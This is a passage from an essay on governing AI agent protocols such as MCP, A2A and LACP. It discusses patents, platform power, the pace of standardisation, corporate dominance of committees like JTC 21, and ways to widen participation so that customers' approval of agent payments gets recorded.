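But a converter, like a gateway, cannot supply a customer's approval if the sender's protocol has no way to record it. So translation reduces lock-in from formats and names much more than lock-in from safeguards.

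### Patents

GSM's history is a poor guide to patents in MCP and A2A. Google released A2A under the Apache License 2.0, which also normally covers contributions to MCP, so a company cannot charge for patents needed to use its own contributions to either protocol. Under the licence, a company that sues anyone, claiming that the licensed work infringes its patents, also loses the patent licences it received for that work.

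If a phone maker contributed to A2A a way of passing approvals between agents, then sued a rival claiming that A2A infringed another of the company's patents, it would lose its licence to the patents of A2A's other contributors.

This protection only works against a patent owner that has contributed something or has licences to lose. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) lists "patent ambush" among the known abuses of standard setting. In a patent ambush, a company reveals a patent only after others have committed to the standard. A licensing firm that sells no agents and has never contributed to MCP could still do this, much as InterDigital could demand cash from phone makers because it had no use for their patents.

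Royalties could also return through mobile networks. If 3GPP writes agent identity into its 6G specifications, its members can charge for patents on it. An assistant might then use a free protocol to reach a shop and one that requires royalties to reach the network. GSM would be a good guide to the network part of the market.

### Power outside the protocol

A protocol's text may matter less than the models, app stores, cloud platforms and identity providers around it. In July 2026, Anthropic listed more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory, about a tenth of the number in the official registry two months earlier. Any travel company can build a server that follows MCP, but Anthropic decides whether to list it in the directory, which Anthropic says millions of people use every day. Mueller and Yoo give the example of Nvidia's CUDA software, which became close to indispensable for training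 advanced models without any standards body approving it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since bypassed CUDA for some functions.

This objection applies to telecommunications as well. China's state-owned operators had influence over Nokia and Ericsson because they bought so much equipment, and phone brands depended on Qualcomm for chips. But in mobile networks, the manufacturers that drafted much of the standards' text had to sell to operators, who could refuse to buy. Anthropic and OpenAI help write MCP and also run assistants that use it. An employer can act as a demanding customer by controlling which servers its staff's agents reach, but an individual user has nobody to do this for them.

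Changes to the text can also shift power from one company to another. MCP's Sampling feature let a tool request generated text from the user's AI application, so a small developer could build a tool without paying for a model. The July revision deprecated Sampling in favor of connecting directly to a model provider. The developer now needs an account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the user's application can no longer inspect or refuse the request. The maintainers may have had sound technical reasons, but few people would have noticed the shift in power because it was listed under deprecated features.

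The conformance tests for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also leave much to the companies that make assistants. Since July, the project has required a matching test before a proposal to change MCP's core can become final. It uses those tests to score its official development kits. Companies don't have to run them on their finished assistants, where the decision whether to ask the customer takes effect.

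### Speed, and the defeat of OSI

Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If ISO had put MCP on the 18-month track when Anthropic released it in November 2024, the work would have finished in May 2026, the same month MCP's maintainers settled the text that removed sessions. ISO could have published a standard for a design that MCP's maintainers were about to abandon.

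A formal body can save time by approving a specification that someone else has finished, and ISO and IEC have a procedure that lets outside organisations submit one. Roberts and Ziosi found that this procedure is still slow compared with AI development, and that its lighter scrutiny creates a risk of corporate capture. A committee would also struggle to change the design of a protocol already used in thousands of products, though it could correct the wording.

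Formal bodies have also tried to write standards before the technology was proven. In the late 1970s ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete plan for computer networking that many governments supported. According to Mueller and Yoo, its designers planned features before anyone had shown that they worked or that users wanted them, and the result was too complicated. The IETF required working implementations before approving a standard. By the early 1990s its protocols, known as TCP/IP, were winning, and the internet still runs on them.

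Earlier languages for software agents failed in a similar way. KQML and FIPA-ACL, both from the 1990s, gave agents precise ways to request, inform and query. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that neither offered a way to find agents across the internet or verify their identities, and that both largely stayed in research prototypes.

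The US Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP, which beat OSI, and made its own network switch to it in 1983. OSI's defeat is therefore much better evidence for testing a design before standardising it than for keeping governments out.

TCP/IP also shows that software can be very hard to replace. The IETF published IPv6, a successor to the internet's addressing system, in the 1990s, but a large share of traffic still uses the old version. Each network gained little by switching before the others did. Adoption of agent standards could stall in the same way, since an airline has little reason to require signed approvals until most assistants send them, and developers have little reason to make their assistants send them until airlines ask.

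Some standards can safely be set early. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) drew lessons for AI from four fields, including telecommunications and the internet. One lesson was to set standards for definitions and measurement early. A formal body could define what counts as a person's approval, or how to measure the delay between a stop order and the moment an agent stops, without fixing any message format.

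### Private standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary standards from open, private bodies are the best practical way to govern AI. They judge this method better than regulation after weighing the faults of both. They reason that companies know the technology better than regulators do, that competing standards let the market drop bad ones, and that private standards can apply across borders. They also doubt that companies would dominate as much as critics fear, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things.

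For agents, the weakest part of this argument is the assumption that companies will adopt standards that cost them money. Mueller and Yoo admit that companies have strong incentives to adopt standards that make products work together, and weaker ones to adopt standards that only add compliance costs. An agent protocol contains both kinds. Every company gains from a common way to call a tool, while a rule that the customer must confirm each payment may reduce sales. MCP is consistent with this, since it fixes message formats but only recommends approval, using the word "SHOULD".

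Mueller and Yoo reply that the threat of regulation, public anger and lawsuits will push companies towards stricter standards. The threat of regulation is doubtful in the United States, where, as they note themselves, political hostility to regulators is growing. Lawsuits are a more convincing source of pressure, because courts can treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. A company whose agent bought two tickets without asking would be in a weaker position if such a standard called for confirmation. Even a standard that only recommended confirmation, with a SHOULD, might help the customer in court.

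### A division of labour

Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to focus on well-established problems and higher-level rules, such as how a company manages risk. Faster organisations, including industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, would write the detailed specifications. Formal bodies would keep their strengths, which are their reputation with governments and their process for certifying companies.

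Roberts and Ziosi base part of their case on the premise that AI systems from different companies have little need to work together. "AI is not like a rail gauge", they write. Mueller and Yoo make a similar assumption. The premise was reasonable for Roberts and Ziosi's subject, bias in language models, and they don't present their findings as true of all AI, but it is wrong for an assistant that has to book a flight through another company's agent. Their interviewees said that OpenAI was largely absent from formal standards bodies, and some thought this was because its products didn't technically need those bodies' standards. OpenAI did help found the Agentic AI Foundation, where the standards were necessary.

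The proposed division can still work despite this correction. ISO could require companies to keep evidence of who approved each payment, and MCP's maintainers could decide which message carries it. The arrangement would fail if the maintainers declined to add such a message, because companies would find it hard to meet the requirement through a protocol with no place for the evidence. Roberts and Ziosi found that few companies adopt international AI standards voluntarily, so a regulator or large customers would probably have to require them to.

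### A telecommunications-style protocol now

*LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2025) calls for a single protocol modelled on telecommunications before fragmentation becomes entrenched. The proposed protocol, LACP, has separate layers for a message's meaning, integrity and delivery. Senders must sign every message, and each transaction has its own number.

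They tested a prototype on one machine. The server rejected a payment that they had changed from 100 to 10,000 after signing, and it also rejected a second copy of a valid message. Signing added about 0.03 milliseconds to each request. It made a 51-byte message six times as large, but a 1,964-byte message only 30 per cent larger.

The proposal's historical argument is less convincing than its experiments. Li and colleagues write that mature telecommunications protocols had security built into every layer, but ETSI deliberately weakened two encryption algorithms, GEA-1 and TEA1, and customers could not find out. Li and colleagues also credit bodies such as 3GPP with preventing dependence on particular vendors, though five companies now sell 96 per cent of the world's radio network equipment. To show fragmentation, they compare seven existing protocols, but these do different jobs, and IBM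 had already merged one of them into A2A.

The best reply is that compulsory signatures and transaction numbers are good ideas whatever ETSI did in the 1990s. Transaction numbers, for example, could help an airline's tool recognise an approved request as one it had already begun, and so avoid reserving a second seat.

Under LACP, the companies involved would still largely decide how much control a customer has over a purchase. In its message for calling a tool, the spending cap is optional, and none of the listed fields is for a person's approval. Li and colleagues carefully applied engineering principles from telecommunications, but a protocol can be secure and reliable in their sense and still let an agent spend money that nobody agreed to spend.

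## Who is absent and what could widen participation

Customers would gain most from a field that records their approval of a payment, but no consumer group is known to have a seat in the groups where companies decide such questions. Companies hold every seat on A2A's steering committee and every guaranteed seat on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. Non-profits that join the foundation for free get no vote. At the IETF, everyone who presented agentproto worked for a company.

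Few participants come from poorer countries. McQuistin and colleagues found that only about 2 per cent of IETF document authors in 2020 came from Africa, Latin America and Oceania combined. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from the global South lack the money and time for AI standards work. Citing Roberts and Ziosi, it adds that staff of big technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week, presumably a total for several employees. ECOS's *Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025), a report led by an environmental coalition, says that consumer interests make up less than 1 per cent of the stakeholders in ISO's technical bodies.

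### The European committee on AI standards

The best-documented case is JTC 21, the committee that writes harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards bodies. Neither publishes a list of the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) identified 143 people on LinkedIn who claimed to take part or were described by others as taking part. It also counted members of the national committees that publish their lists.

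| Committee | People counted | Business | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

None of these counts separates AI safety researchers from other academics.

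The JTC 21 figures are rough because they don't cover all of the committee's experts, whom the European Commission numbered at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the business share would fall to 39 per cent if the 57 missing experts all came from outside business, or rise to 68 per cent if they all came from business. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants looking for clients probably have more reason to list it than civil servants do.

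Euronews (2025) described the organisation as a campaign group, and the subtitle of the organisation's report, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards", is stronger than its counts support. The organisation identified 11 current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, about 8 per cent of the people it found. The stronger evidence comes from interviews, several of them anonymous. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. This matters because the delegations hold the votes, although their heads have to present the position their national committee agreed.

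In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority in JTC 21, but in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025. The Commission gave no breakdown or response rate, and the results are on an internal platform.

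Both accounts could be accurate. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 24 consultants as business. If seven of them had described themselves as independent, its sample would have had a non-business majority of 72 to 71.

### What it costs to take part

Fees are the most visible barrier. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, and one $350,000 Platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation would use up most of that.

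The time required can be a bigger barrier. The average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). An expert who works on it one day a week will have given more than a year of full-time work, and usually pays for travel and hotels as well. A company can recover the expense through sales, but a consumer group has nothing to sell. Gaining a typical chair's experience takes even longer. The average 3GPP chair had attended about 113 meetings, which would take a newcomer almost 19 years at six meetings a year.

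Newcomers also have to learn the procedures and technical language, often without seeing the drafts first. One non-profit expert on JTC 21 waited nine months for access to documents, while some colleagues had 20 years of experience. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the bodies that cooperate on them. Their code of conduct also restricts naming other participants without their consent, but only for information missing from the official minutes, which is a narrower rule than Corporate Europe Observatory implied. Most of the experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) thought the barriers to civil society in JTC 21 were prohibitive.

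An open mailing list removes the secrecy and the membership fee, but it provides no funding for people to read it. The IETF's debate on wiretapping alone ran to thousands of emails. A consumer group would have to follow a discussion for months and recognise the one message that proposes changing a requirement (MUST) to a recommendation (SHOULD). Anyone can also post a proposal for MCP on GitHub, but a maintainer has to sponsor it. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, lists tokenism among the risks for civil society in AI governance, and an open list with no support for newcomers could easily lead to it.

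### Paying people to take part

The EU already pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standards bodies. Together, their grants average about €4.2 million a year and cover every subject from toys to AI. The organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC technical group and submit formal opinions on drafts, but they cannot vote.

Funding for the organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and so did their technical work. New laws also gave them more to do in those years, so money may not explain the whole increase. But in JTC 21 they have gained leadership positions as well as seats. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. This is good evidence that funding gets people onto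 committees. The evidence that they change the text of the standards is weaker, because it is mainly their own belief that they do.

The funding also doesn't guarantee access to ISO and IEC, where much of the drafting happens. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Each ISO and IEC committee votes on whether to admit an outside organisation, and some have turned down ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards. The four categories leave out human-rights groups and safety researchers, though the Commission has funded some other civil-society participation through separate grants.

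How governments pay for participation also matters. Orgalim, which represents European technology industries, wants funding for small firms and tax incentives for companies that take part, but the tax incentives would mostly reward companies that already attend. China's payments per proposal encouraged padding, so it would be better to pay for time and travel, and to let recipients oppose a draft without losing money.

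### Disclosing employers and limiting their seats

The IETF publishes attendees' employers, so anyone can count the 36 people from Huawei at the agentproto session. The platform JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert, even to Commission officials.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That is a good argument against barring people with an interest, but not against publishing who employs them. The Commission also wanted to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Free drafts might well make standards harder to sell, but a list of names is unlikely to, because it can't be used in place of a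 standard.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the public record of the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Any disclosure rule would need to make consultants name their clients. Otherwise a company could hide its involvement by hiring one.

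Limiting the seats one employer can hold would break up a bloc that disclosure only makes visible. JTC 21 could cap the number of national delegations in which one employer's staff speak, and MCP could require its two lead maintainers to work for different companies. The MCP rule would end Anthropic's sole control of the veto while keeping the maintainers' technical knowledge in the project.

However, limits do little for outsiders, who still have no seat in A2A even though it gives each company only one. A body that wants a consumer representative has to reserve a place for one. ECOS (2025) has asked for alternatives to traditional voting to offset civil society's small numbers. One option would be to let a funded public-interest group delay a draft until the committee has answered the group's objection in writing, which is close to how rough consensus is supposed to work at the IETF.

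### A required safety section

IETF authors must include a section on security considerations in every RFC. The rule lets readers see what the authors thought about attacks, but it doesn't ensure that they thought carefully. RFC 3552 (2003), the IETF's guidelines for writing these sections, acknowledged that such sections had historically been relatively weak. Volunteers from a security directorate now also review drafts, which gives authors a better reason to take the section seriously.

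Guidance on human rights has less force. *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017), or RFC 8280, draws on IETF documents, discussions and interviews with participants. It gives protocol designers a list of questions on subjects such as privacy, accessibility, anonymity and resistance to censorship. One is whether people can implement the protocol without a single point of control, which would be a useful question about China's registration providers for agents. But RFC 8280 came from a research group, not from the IETF's standards process, and protocol designers are free to ignore it. RFC 9620 revised the questions in 2024 but left them voluntary, so we can learn little from this guidance about what a compulsory section would achieve.

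Standards groups could require each agent proposal to explain how a person would see, refuse, limit or stop the action it makes possible. Authors who chose SHOULD rather than MUST for an approval rule would have to say why. MCP could add this requirement with fairly little extra work, since it already requires a matching test before a core change becomes final. Someone other than the authors would need the power to send back a proposal whose explanation is poor, as Roman Danyliw did with the draft charter of the IETF's discovery group.

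### Public review and procurement

Before CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, they put the draft out for public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national body. Groups that could not afford to attend six years of meetings can still read the finished draft at this stage.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC weakened this process for the AI standards to save time. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. If a disability group pointed out that blind users cannot operate the stop control described in a draft, the committee could accept the point and still publish the faulty text, and companies could rely on it until the revision. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. Public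 review works better if the committee has to answer substantive comments before publication. Otherwise, a large number of comments, such as the 600 on China's agent series, shows that people were interested but not that they had any effect.

Procurement could help customers without changing who sits on a committee. If a government department refused to buy any agent that keeps no record of who approved each payment, suppliers would have a reason to ask for such a record in MCP or A2A. Buyers could also favour protocols whose maintainers disclose their employers. However, there is little evidence that purchasing rules have widened participation, and they cannot make an unwanted standard succeed. The US government required OSI products in its own purchasing from 1990, but OSI still failed to gain wide adoption. Small suppliers may also struggle with the cost of proving compliance.

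### Would more participants slow the work?

The main objection to widening participation is that extra participants cause delay, and that companies will respond by moving the work to private consortia. Simcoe's study of the IETF only partly supports this objection. Submissions from academic and non-profit authors took longer, but so did standards with more commercial participation.

Commercial interests also seem to have caused one of the longest delays in JTC 21. According to an anonymous expert on the committee, large American companies pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, whose editor at ISO and IEC worked for Microsoft. The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. The Commission eventually found the standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, rather than the risks to people's health,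 safety and rights that the AI Act covers.

Companies' threat to leave is more serious for agent protocols than for harmonised standards. Anthropic and Google wrote their protocols outside the formal standards bodies, even though no consumer group had driven them away, and they could do so again. Companies have more reason to stay for harmonised standards, because following one gives them a legal advantage that a private specification normally doesn't.

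That difference may shrink. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law that would cut the average time from six years to four and let other standards organisations contribute. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. The small-business association SMEunited warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) called for stronger representation of small firms. If private consortia want legal recognition for their specifications, EU legislators can ask for open drafts and published affiliations in return.

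The remedies also differ in how much delay they would cause. Publishing participants' employers would cause no delay, and a safety section might add a few days to a proposal. New voting seats would probably slow decisions more, so they make the most sense for the few decisions that need them.

### Expertise and representation

Deciding how an airline's server should check a token takes expertise. Most customers want the check to work and have no view on how it is done. A committee of good engineers from three companies will probably design a better check than a balanced committee that does not understand OAuth.

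Engineers can estimate how many mistaken purchases a confirmation would prevent and how many people it would annoy, but those estimates don't settle whether an agent may spend €280 without asking. Standards committees are less representative on questions like this, and they have less authority to decide them. ANEC's *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* argues that standards must not decide questions of fundamental rights and that legislators should define the essential requirements, which would leave unbalanced committees with fewer political decisions. At a hearing that EESC (2026) summarised, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum went further and proposed that an accountable body with balanced representation should develop the standards that the Commission requests.

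That would work for rules that legislators can anticipate, such as a legal duty to get consent before a payment. But many choices about values look technical until somebody examines them. ISO and IEC's AI standards used a definition of risk that would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against profit, and according to the same anonymous expert, nobody challenged it there until JTC 21 considered it as a basis for law. To spot the problem, a participant had to understand both the standard and what it would mean for people affected by an AI system's decisions. People who understand both are probably the scarcest of all, and the companies that write agent protocols can usually pay them more than a consumer group can.
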